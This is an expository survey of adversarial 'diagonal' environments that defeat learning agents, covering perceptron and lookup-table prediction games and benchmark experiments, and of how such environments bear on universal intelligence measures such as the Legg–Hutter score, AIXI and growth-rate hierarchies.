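| Round | Last two bits | Weights | Sum | Guess | Bit emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, −0.8 | −0.3 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1, −1 | −1.5, 0.2 | −1.7 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1, +1 | −0.5, −0.8 | −1.3 | −1 | +1 |

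After round 4, the weights and the last two bits are back at their starting values, so the same four bits repeat forever. A predictor that copies the bit from four rounds earlier is right from round 5 onwards.

Larger networks produce sequences that take much longer to repeat. In *Generation of unpredictable time series by a Neural Network*, Metzler, Kinzel and colleagues ran the construction from 1,000 random starting points for each network size and found an average cycle of about $2.2^N$ bits, or about 7 million bits for $N = 20$. When the weights stay fixed and the sequence follows the guesses instead of contradicting them, the cycle is usually shorter than $2N$ bits, or 40 bits for $N = 20$.

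### Less regular than coin tosses

The contradicted perceptron produces a sequence that looks almost random, but Metzler and colleagues found systematic differences. They trace these to the learning rule, under which each weight keeps a running total:

$$w_j(t) = w_j(0) + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{t} S_i S_{i-j}$$

Here $S_i$ is the $i$-th bit, $w_j$ is the weight for the bit $j$ places back, and $\eta/N$ is the step. The sum is the number of times bits $j$ places apart have agreed, minus the number of times they have differed.

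Each contradicted guess pushes the weights back and keeps them from growing large, so these sums can't grow large either. For $N = 50$, the typical weight size found in the simulations implies sums in the single digits, however long the sequence runs. In two million coin tosses, a typical sum would be about 1,400. The sequence therefore has even less short-range regularity than coin tosses, and the perceptron can use only short-range regularity.

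In a run of five million steps with $N = 50$, the strings 00000000, 11111111, 01010101 and 10101010 were all much rarer than they would be among coin tosses. Bits that are an even number of places apart, between $N$ and $2N$, also differ more often than they agree. A predictor that looked back further than 50 bits could exploit this.

### Other predictors on the same sequence

Metzler and colleagues point out that the sequence makes only one algorithm, with one set of starting parameters, fail completely. A second perceptron with different starting weights, which the sequence was not built against, still does far worse than guessing. *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* reports an error rate of about 78% for it.

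The same figure shows a weakness in the sequence. Reversing the second perceptron's guesses would give 78% accuracy, so someone who knows the learning rule can predict most of the bits without knowing the original starting weights. If a secure pseudorandom generator had produced the sequence, no fast predictor without the key could do this.

The starting parameters hardly matter for another kind of predictor, which looks up the last $N$ bits in a table and guesses the bit that followed them last time. In the sequence that contradicts it, each recurring $N$-bit string is followed by the opposite of the bit that followed it the time before. *Antipersistent binary time series* studies such sequences as walks on a graph.

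For $N = 2$, start with the history 00 and a table that contains only 0s. The environment then emits 11101000 and repeats it forever. The predictor replaces the starting value of each table entry the first time it uses that entry, and all four two-bit strings have come up by round 5. So on this sequence, the predictor would be wrong in every round from the sixth onwards with any of the sixteen possible starting tables. Metzler's *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* (2002) gives the general condition, which is that the predictors forget their initial state quickly enough.

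For $N = 10$, one sequence eventually defeats all $2^{1024}$ possible starting tables. No experiment could try that many, but we know the result holds because every table must replace its entries, whatever they were. There is no comparable argument for the perceptron, so the simulations support a claim about typical starting weights but can't establish one about all of them. A claim about every agent below some size would be even harder to establish, since it would also have to cover every other learning rule.

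A slightly larger table avoids this failure entirely. Each three-bit string occurs exactly once in the repeating sequence 11101000, so a predictor with a three-bit table is right in every round once it has seen the full cycle. Metzler reports a general pattern in which predictors with a longer memory than the target reach 100% accuracy, while those with an equal or shorter memory usually stay below 50%. Each extra bit of history doubles the number of table entries, so the table that is certain to succeed here is twice the size of the one that is certain to fail.

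Sequences like these can arise without anyone building them. In the minority game, many players each choose one of two options, and the smaller group wins. If most players use the same method to predict the winner, they choose the same option, and it loses. Metzler finds that many versions of the game, under certain settings, produce outcomes close to a sequence that contradicts a single predictor representing the majority.

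### Hibbard's lookup tables

Hibbard tested the prediction game in software with two simple agents, a predictor and an evader. Each used a lookup table to learn the other's behaviour, and the size of the table measured its resources. The players normally started with tables of equal size. Winning a round enlarged a player's table, and losing shrank it. Another setting let the total resources grow, so one player's table could grow without the other's shrinking.

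Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually got all the resources and kept them. Hibbard takes this as evidence that the game is an unstable arms race even at reasonable levels of computation. He doesn't report scores, the number of rounds, or how much larger a table must be to win reliably.

The first half of his result, that one side gets everything, is weak evidence for an arms race, because luck alone can produce it. Suppose each player starts with 100 table entries, a fair coin decides every round, and the loser gives the winner one entry. One player will hold all 200 after an average of 10,000 rounds, although neither was ever more likely to win. The second half, that the winning side keeps everything, is more informative because it suggests that a large table does beat a very small one. If rounds could still go either way, a player who had got everything by luck would soon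 start losing some of it.

Hibbard's trials with more randomness support the same conclusion. He had inserted occasional random choices so that the trials wouldn't all end identically. When he made them more frequent, neither side could keep all the resources. This is consistent with matching pennies, where random play protects a player against any opponent. The choices here were only pseudorandom, but simple lookup tables can't predict them. People are worse at playing randomly. Kinzel shows that a perceptron can learn to predict the bits a person enters, even when the person is trying to be random.

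Hibbard's data therefore support a limited version of his claim, that a very large advantage in memory is self-sustaining among simple table-based players that rarely act at random. An experiment could test whether a small advantage also wins by holding the table sizes fixed and measuring the share of rounds won at each ratio of sizes.

The answer would depend on the smaller player's strategy as well as the ratio. Metzler's table predictor loses every round to a fixed sequence that a table twice as large predicts perfectly. By contrast, Ben-Porath's theorem shows that a well-chosen small automaton can compete with one that has vastly more states. Hibbard also suggests that this arms race may help explain growing income inequality, but trials with two lookup tables provide little support for a claim about whole economies.

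### Standard learning agents and the tempting button

Alexander and colleagues tested learning agents in extended environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They built a library of 25 such environments. In one, the agent's own program plays both sides of Hibbard's game. In another, the button game, pushing a button always earns an immediate reward, but in rounds without a button, the agent loses more than that reward if it would have pushed one.

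Four standard algorithms each played the button game for 100,000 rounds, and every test was repeated with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. DQN estimates these rewards with a neural network. A2C and PPO train a network that outputs the probability of each action.

| Algorithm | Average reward per round | Implied rate of pushing |
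|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. If an agent and its simulated copy each push with probability $p$, the agent earns an average of $0.5 - p$ per round. An agent that ignored its rewards and pushed half the time would therefore average 0, better than all four algorithms.

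The algorithms fail because they learn to take the actions that are rewarded, and pushing is always rewarded when there is a button. When there is no button, every action earns the same reward, so the agent can't discover by trying different actions that its readiness to push lowers its score. PPO's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it learned more about how the game works, since an agent that was just slower to learn to push would also score higher.

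Simulation alone doesn't make an environment difficult for these agents. Alexander and colleagues also built a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which a copy of the agent serves as the predictor. Standard agents quickly learned to take only the closed box. The copy receives the same training as the agent and makes the same choice, so taking one box reliably earns more reward, as a good action would in an ordinary environment. In the button game, by contrast, the reward often depends on an action that the agent had no opportunity to take.

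### How the copies work

Simulating the agent from scratch in every round would be far too slow. The environments therefore create a copy of the agent at the start and train it alongside the original, changing only what the hypothetical situation requires. This worked for 23 of the 25 environments that Alexander and colleagues first designed. One exception rewards an agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse. Each new round adds an event to the beginning of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a fresh copy on all of it. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this takes about 50 million training steps instead of 10,000. The researchers replaced the two slow environments with others in the benchmark.

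A copy is useful only if it acts as the agent would. The method therefore requires copies with identical training to make identical choices, for example by reading random numbers from a shared list. This prevents the agent from making private random choices, which were its best protection in matching pennies. The trials therefore don't measure how well an agent would do if the environment couldn't reproduce its random choices.

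### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check, which makes an agent repeat its first action if its history contains an action it would not have taken. One of the environments they used to test it rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. In each round, the environment determines what the agent would do if every past reward had been 0. The agent gets $+1$ for taking that action and $-1$ for any other. This is hard for an ordinary learner because once rewards influence its choices, those choices tend to differ from the ones it would have made if every reward had been 0.

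With the reality check, the difficulty disappears after the first such difference. The copy's history then contains an action that the copy would not have taken, so the copy repeats its first action forever. From then on, the environment rewards that one action and punishes all others, which is easy to learn.

To make lucky successes less likely, Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compare the combination to a game with two joysticks that differ only in colour, where the player is penalised for using a different joystick from the one they would have used if all past rewards had been 0. A second combination rewards the agent for behaving as if it had a particular learning rate, the setting that determines how strongly each experience changes the agent.

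They ran DQN and PPO in each combination, with and without the reality check, for 10,000 attempts at balancing the pole, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They report that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations. They show the gains as learning curves but don't state their size.

A modified agent scores higher without understanding the environment any better, because its copy has become simple, which makes the environment simple too. On any history that actually occurs, it acts exactly as the original would, and it never freezes. The modification therefore gives no protection against a diagonal environment, which simulates the agent only on its real history.

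### Changing the size of the network

Alexander and colleagues compared different algorithms but did not vary the size of any one agent. Kinzel reports simulations that measure how much a perceptron of a given size can learn. The environment repeats a string of random bits forever, much like the small automaton in Neyman's proof. A perceptron with $N$ weights can typically learn to predict every bit if the string is no longer than about $1.7N$. With 1,000 weights, it can learn a string of about 1,700 bits, far more than the 20 bits that a million-state automaton can store. Nobody had derived the figure of 1.7 mathematically, although the corresponding limit for unrelated examples, $2N$, has been proven.

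In further simulations, Kinzel trained a student perceptron on a repeating sequence of bits generated by a teacher perceptron with fixed weights. The student learned to predict every bit, but in large networks its weights had almost nothing in common with the teacher's. When the teacher generated a chaotic sequence of real numbers instead, the student's weights came to match the teacher's almost exactly, yet its forecasts were no better than guesses after a few steps because tiny errors grew exponentially. An agent that has nearly worked out its environment's program may therefore still be unable to predict far ahead.

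Lewandowski and colleagues, who argue that an agent inside its world is always smaller than that world, tested how size affects an agent that observes only its own actions. One part of the agent, the policy, chooses actions, while another part predicts them. The score is a practical version of interactivity and compares the predictor with a frozen copy of itself:

$$\sum_k \left(\text{error of the frozen copy}_k^{\,2} - \text{error of the learning predictor}_k^{\,2}\right)$$

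If the squared errors add up to 5 for the frozen copy and 2 for the learning predictor, the score is 3. The policy gains little by acting at random, because both predictors do badly, or by repeating one action, because both do well. To score highly, it has to act in ways that the frozen copy predicts badly but the learning predictor can learn to predict.

Lewandowski and colleagues tried deep linear networks and deep ReLU networks as the policy. Linear networks only add and multiply by weights, while ReLU networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent many more functions. The linear networks kept up their score by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. The ReLU networks' actions had no predictable structure, and their score collapsed. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot but also made the score oscillate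 more.

The trials give only limited support to the idea that larger agents adapt better. Adding linear layers doesn't let a network represent any new functions. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, the larger networks do better because they can change their function more quickly. A ReLU network with twice as many units per layer can reproduce anything a linear one computes, so the collapse points to a problem with training rather than a lack of capacity. Since the agent faced no opponent and received no outside observations, the trials don't measure whether a larger agent can succeed in an environment that defeats a smaller one.

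## What the results imply for universal intelligence measures

Every computable agent fails in some computable environment, so scoring agents over all environments requires deciding how much those failures count. In the best-known score, a failure in a complicated environment barely affects the total, because each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. Other measures rank agents entirely by the adversarial environments they learn to predict.

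### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The weight is about one in a thousand for an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long, and about one in a million for 20 bits.

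One simple environment gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that bases its statistics only on the latest observation misses this pattern, while one that also keeps track of its last two actions finds it and scores higher. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays only chess, and chess is a single environment with a fairly long program.

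Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, even when this leads to disaster. Suppose someone lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note the first twelve times, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. An intelligent player will notice the pattern, keep saying yes and die, while a less intelligent player may miss the pattern, say no and survive.

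AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. Suppose a lottery draws each environment $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the agent doesn't know which one it got. (Any leftover probability goes to an environment without rewards.) An agent's expected reward in this lottery is its score. By definition, AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward in the lottery, given everything it has observed, so no agent can score higher. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the same equivalence for other choices of weights. AIXI is incomputable because no program can compute $K$.

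### What one diagonal environment can cost

An agent that fails in $\mu$ loses at most $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of its score. This loss is very small if $\mu$ defeats every agent shorter than $n$ bits. The environment's hard-coded agent must then have at least $n$ bits, and it is at most a constant $c'$ longer than the environment's program. The program therefore has at least $n-c'$ bits, so the environment's weight is at most $2^{-(n-c')}$.

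For $n = 100$, this is about $10^{-30}$ if we ignore the constant $c'$, which depends on the reference machine. But if $c'$ is 300 bits, the bound is useless for $n = 100$, though for $n = 1{,}000$ it is still $2^{-700}$, or about $10^{-211}$. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on randomly generated environment programs. Such a test would practically never include an environment this rare.

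The loss can be smaller still. Since the total reward is at most 1, the rewards must shrink towards zero in later rounds. Suppose a correct guess in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$, and a predictor errs only in rounds 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on. It errs infinitely often but loses less than $2^{-999}$ of the available reward. Legg's construction guarantees errors only from some round $r$ onwards, and $r$ may be very large, so short agents may still collect nearly all of the reward.

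An environment built against one particular agent can have a much larger weight. "Always 0" gets every bit wrong on 1111…, which has a very short program, so this failure noticeably lowers its score. Legg's bound also guarantees a minimum weight, because the diagonal environment is at most $c$ bits longer than the agent $p$. With $c = 300$, a 1,000-bit agent misses out on at least $2^{-1300}$ of score, or about $10^{-391}$, in an environment where another agent would get the full reward.

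These limits apply to the weight of a single environment. Infinitely many environments defeat every agent shorter than 1,000 bits, and their combined weight may exceed the limit on each one. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score, so the remaining environments, including any diagonal ones, have a negligible combined effect.

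No program, however, can produce such a list for every desired accuracy. If one could, a short program could use the list to build an environment missing from it, but an environment with a short program has too much weight to be left off.

### Why the loss is not a distance from the maximum

A 1,000-bit agent misses at least $10^{-391}$ in its diagonal environment, but its total score doesn't have to be that far below the maximum, because no agent can get the best possible result in every environment at once. Suppose the two-door environment that rewards going left has a weight of 1/8, and the one with the doors swapped has a weight of 1/16. The best results add up to 3/16, but no agent can get more than 1/8 from the pair. An agent that goes left gets this highest possible total even though it fails completely in the swapped environment.

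AIXI fails in some environments too. Hibbard notes that an environment can store a table of AIXI's behaviour in the first $n$ rounds and use it to give AIXI a reward of 0 in each of those rounds, while another agent gets 1 in each. This environment is computable although AIXI is not, because the table is finite. AIXI still has the maximum score, because any agent that did better in this environment would lose at least as much in others.

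An ordinary agent in its diagonal environment is in a similar position. It could collect the missing reward by acting differently, but it would also act differently in every other environment that produces the same history. Whether the change raises its total score depends on all these environments.

No computable agent reaches the maximum score, but some come as close as desired. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. A program can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ rounds in a table and do anything afterwards. If $k$ is large, the later rounds hardly affect the score.

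Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that some theorem limits how high a computable agent can score. The table rules out any such limit below AIXI's own score, at least with discounting. The table is impractical, though. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, and the agent receives one of two possible signals per round, a table that covers 99% of the total weight needs about $10^{138}$ entries.

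Leike and Hutter also show that no agent is better than another in every environment. If two agents behave differently, there is a history after which they choose different actions. One environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for any other. Another environment can do the reverse. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on the environments' weights, which depend on the reference machine.

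### Reference machines that reverse the ranking

Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but weights depend exponentially on length, so they can change by an enormous constant factor. Hibbard uses this to give any chosen environment $\mu$ half the total weight. His machine computes $\mu$ when it receives the one-bit program "1". It never halts on programs that start with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1. If a program starts with $n+1$ zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as the original machine would.

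The chosen environment now has a weight of 1/2, and programs for all other environments are $n+1$ bits longer than before. For $n = 20$, those environments together weigh less than one in two million. If $\mu$ is some agent's diagonal environment, that agent scores close to 0, while the hard-coded agent for $\mu$ scores close to 1/2, nearly the maximum. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, concludes that the score is unbiased only if the machine is constrained in some way.

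Leike and Hutter need only AIXI's first action to build an environment that can put it near the bottom of the intelligence scale. In this environment, the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and always 1 otherwise. If it has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that chooses a different first action scores at least 0.99. An AIXI built for the new weights would also choose a different first action and again have the highest score.

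Adding a "dogmatic" environment to the lottery can also make AIXI imitate any computable agent $\pi$. This environment behaves like the original lottery as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and gives 0 reward forever after the first deviation. It is the reverse of a diagonal environment. If the dogmatic environment and the original lottery have weights in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, AIXI expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ reward from deviating. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it therefore copies $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another action would earn the maximum.

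Experience can't correct this, because everything AIXI sees while copying $\pi$ is equally likely in the dogmatic environment and the original lottery. If $\pi$ correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward is an exception, since later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

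If $\pi$ is an agent that does almost as badly as possible, AIXI with dogmatic weights scores close to the minimum on the original test. If the dogmatic weights define the test instead, $\pi$ scores close to the maximum, even if it never does anything.

A third construction gives all agents the same score when only the first $m$ rounds count. Every program on the new machine begins with a string of $m$ bits, and the machine flips the agent's action in each round where the string has a 1. All strings have the same weight, so, like a one-time pad, they remove any connection between the agent's actions and its expected rewards.

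### Attempts to rule out bad machines

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the reference machine can affect how agents compare. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity and expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

Such a limit protects the score against complicated diagonal environments. Suppose the original machine can imitate the new one with a program of at most 100 bits. An environment that needs 1,000 bits on the original machine then needs at least 900 on the new one, so its weight is at most $2^{-900}$. Hibbard's construction would violate the limit, because a program that imitates his machine must contain the chosen environment.

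The limit is less effective against dogmatic weights. Leike and Hutter calculate how long a program each machine needs to imitate the other. The original machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a program about as long as the programs for $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the original machine combined. The dogmatic machine can imitate the original with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, or about 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 1/1000$. All of these programs can be short if $\pi$ is "do nothing". Two machines can therefore imitate each other with short programs even though doing nothing scores within 1/1000 of the maximum on one of them.

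This way of judging machines also requires someone to choose an original machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by weighting machines by how easily they emulate one another and looking for a distribution that this process leaves unchanged. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

Another response is to make the agent explore, for example by Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions as a remedy for bad weights. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. This can improve the agent's long-run behaviour, but it doesn't fix the score, which AIXI already maximises without extra exploration. Exploring can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average whichever machine is used, but has to take actions that it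 knows are likely to be extremely harmful.

Hibbard prefers to change the weights, but he first shows that equal weights would not work. He considers environments with a fixed number of states that never return to a state they have left, so each reward comes from a table entry that the agent uses at most once. For every environment with a 0 in that entry, there is an otherwise identical one with a 1. If 0 and 1 are the only rewards, every agent therefore averages exactly one half under equal weights. Legg and Hutter had already answered an objection based on such "no free lunch" results by pointing out that their own weights are unequal.

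Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a lower and an upper limit on their length. The lower limit keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score, and the upper limit excludes the diagonal environments of agents above a certain complexity. The choice of language still affects the score, but Hibbard accepts this because he wants the weights to reflect the physical world in which people formed their idea of intelligence.

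### Why one environment cannot be the whole test

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, asks whether a single well-chosen environment could replace the sum, and proves that no deterministic one can. Suppose a deterministic agent $A$ takes actions $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ in a deterministic environment $e$, and agent $B$ takes action $a_i in round $i$ whatever it observes. Both agents take the same actions in $e$ and therefore get the same rewards. So for every such agent $A$, however intelligent, there is an agent that ignores its inputs and scores the same in $e$.

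If $e$ is a video game, $B$ is a recording of $A$'s button presses. $B$ does as well as $A$ in this game but can't react to anything in a different one.

Alexander's lemma shows that agents with equal scores may differ completely in ability. This is different from a defeat result, which shows that certain agents score badly, and it holds even for an environment in which every agent gets the full reward. An environment that defeats every agent shorter than 1,000 bits would be a poor test, because short agents of very different ability could all fail there, and a longer agent that succeeded might just be replaying stored actions.

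The proof works only if the environment is deterministic. Suppose an environment tosses a coin in each round, shows the result, and rewards the agent for repeating it. An agent that pays attention to the coin is right every time, while one that replays a fixed sequence of actions is right only half the time on average. The Legg–Hutter score is itself the expected reward in a single environment that draws its rules at random. One such environment can therefore serve as the test, but someone still has to choose the probabilities.

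Alexander proposes avoiding numerical weights by treating each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, any voting rule with certain reasonable properties makes one voter a dictator, which would amount to testing agents in a single environment.

With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible. They use a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of voters are large enough to win. No finite set is large enough, so no finite number of diagonal environments can affect a comparison between agents. But nobody can write down a concrete free ultrafilter, so nobody can carry out the comparison in general.

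### Measures that count computing time

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. For practical tests, however, they suggest counting the environment's running time. Levin's complexity, Kt, does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 500-bit program that runs for $2^{60}$ steps counts as 560 bits. Unlike $K$, Kt is computable.

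Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses this measure to grade puzzles. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12. The test includes only sequences with one explanation that is clearly simpler than the rest. The examiner selects them without knowing who will take the test, so none is aimed at a particular agent.

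In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe extended this approach to environments that respond to the agent. An examiner can stop their "anytime" test at any point and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test counts an environment's response time towards its complexity. A diagonal environment has to repeat the agent's calculation before it can respond, so it has little effect on the agent's score, and the slower the agent, the smaller the effect.

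In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's measure uses only finitely many environments, so it can't distinguish between agents above some level of intelligence. He also objects that the Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to easy environments than to hard ones.

Hibbard's own measure defines a predictor's intelligence as the highest level at which it eventually predicts every evader without further errors. The levels come from a list of the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using ordinary arithmetic and loops with a number of repetitions fixed in advance. Evaders at level $m$ can run for no more steps than the largest value that any of the first $m$ functions has reached so far. Hibbard suggests starting the list with constant limits of 1 to 100 steps, followed by limits of $k$, $2k$, and so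 on up to $100k$ steps in round $k$.

In this measure, diagonal environments limit the level a predictor can reach. If a predictor's running time stays below some primitive recursive function, so does that of an evader that runs the predictor and flips each guess. The evader therefore belongs to some level, and the predictor can't reach that level. By Hibbard's earlier result on time limits, each level has a predictor that reaches it, so the scale has no highest level.

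In a second version, level $m$ contains all evaders with at most $m$ internal states. Predictors at the same level differ in how many rounds they take to stop making errors. Makarov's bound for finite automata implies that a predictor needs on the order of $2^m$ states to reach level $m$. A predictor with a million states therefore can't get far beyond level 20, and doubling its number of states raises this limit by only one level.

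Both versions are all-or-nothing. A predictor that errs once in a million rounds against one very simple evader may get a score of 0, even if it predicts every other evader perfectly. The same errors would hardly affect its Legg–Hutter score. Hibbard suggests relaxing the standard so that a predictor passes if it is right in some fixed share of rounds, set above one half.

### Growth rates in place of levels

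Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, keep the prediction game but replace the levels, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. They also correct Hibbard's definition of running time. Because an evader may take longer against some opponents than others, they use the longest time it takes on any sequence of $n$ guesses. They then classify predictors by how fast this time must grow with $n$ for an evader to escape.

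One classification uses big-O notation. A predictor has measure $O(n^2)$ if it learns every evader whose running time is eventually at most some constant times $n^2$. For any computable rate $f(n)$, some predictor has measure $O(f(n))$. It searches through possible evaders and gives each $n f(n) + 1$ steps, which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of $f(n)$. The classes are nested (a predictor with measure $O(n^3)$ also has measure $O(n^2)$), so they form a taxonomy of predictors rather than giving each one a single number.

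Another classification uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is $\omega$, followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and eventually $\omega^2$ and $\omega^\omega$. In one standard system, $\omega$ stands for the growth rate $n$, $\omega^2$ for $n^2$, and $\omega^\omega$ for $n^n$. A predictor's score is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the ordinal of every growth rate for which it learns all the evaders.

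Diagonal environments set the scale in both systems, because a predictor's own running time again limits its score.

No program can compute Hibbard's original score, or even decide which of two predictors scores higher. Let $p$ be a predictor that scores higher than the predictor "always 1", which never learns to predict "always 0". For any program $M$, we can build a predictor that guesses 1 until $M$ halts and then guesses as $p$ would. This predictor scores higher than "always 1" if and only if $M$ halts, so a program that could compare their scores would solve the halting problem.

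The measures assess performance in only one game. Alexander and Hibbard suggest instructing a general AI system to play the predictor and using the result as a measure of its intelligence. They concede that this is only an approximation, since a system might be poor at prediction but very intelligent in other ways, and they compare it to ranking systems by their strength at chess. In addition, the predictors known to reach high levels work by brute-force search through programs, so a high score can reflect little more than an enormous amount of computing time.

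### Whether real numbers are fine enough

Alexander and Hibbard turned to ordinals partly because real numbers cannot measure the growth of all functions. They require that faster growth always gets a higher number and that the numbers have no upper limit. Suppose some real-valued scale meets both conditions. Choose functions $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ with numbers above 0, 1, 2 and so on, and define

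$$g(n) = f_0(n) + f_1(n) + \ldots + f_n(n) + 1$$

For every $k$, $g$ is larger than $f_k$ from $n = k$ onwards, so its number would have to be higher than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number. The proof is another diagonal construction, since $g$ outgrows every function on a list.

The theorem covers all functions, but the running time of a total program is always computable. If we consider only computable functions, the proof fails, because there may be no program that lists $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$, and $g$ may then be incomputable. For computable functions, a real-valued scale that meets both conditions exists. There are only countably many of these functions, so we can arrange them in a single order that respects growth and assign numbers along it without an upper limit.

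Such a scale can't have equal steps. The rates $n$, $n^2$, $n^3$ and so on all stay below $2^n$, so their numbers must get closer together. Alexander and Hibbard make a similar point about intelligence. They find it plausible that there is an infinite series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another agent more intelligent than all of them. Real-valued scores can't represent this if every significant improvement must add at least 1, but they can if the steps may shrink. In the Legg–Hutter score the steps must shrink, because the score never exceeds 1.

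Alexander and Pedersen argue in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024) that the Legg–Hutter score itself is too coarse. Their "Garden of Eden" environment gives a reward of 1 at the start and a reward of −1 the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. One agent performs that action with probability 1% in each round, and another with probability 99%. The first has a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds, and the second has a chance of one in $10^{200}$. But both are certain to perform the action eventually, so both have an expected total reward of 0.

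To make this affect the score, Alexander and Pedersen allow negative rewards and choose a special reference machine. On this machine, nearly every environment has a program of the same length as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards gains in one exactly what it loses in the other. Only the Garden of Eden, with a one-bit program, and its mirror image, with a two-bit program, don't cancel out. The score of such an agent is therefore

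$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) V = \tfrac{1}{4} V$$

where $V$ is its expected reward in the garden. An agent that never performs the forbidden action scores 1/4, while the 1% and 99% agents both score 0.

Alexander and Pedersen propose scoring agents with hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, so that the two agents can get different, infinitely small scores. This wouldn't make diagonal environments more important, because a weight such as $2^{-1000}$ is an ordinary positive number and is larger than every infinitely small difference.

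Discounting would separate the two agents without any new numbers. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the 1% agent earns about 0.50 in the garden and the 99% agent about 0.01. Legg and Hutter avoided discounting because they wanted a definition without an adjustable parameter. The tie therefore comes from adding rewards over an infinite future without discounting, and from choosing a machine that cancels out almost everything else.
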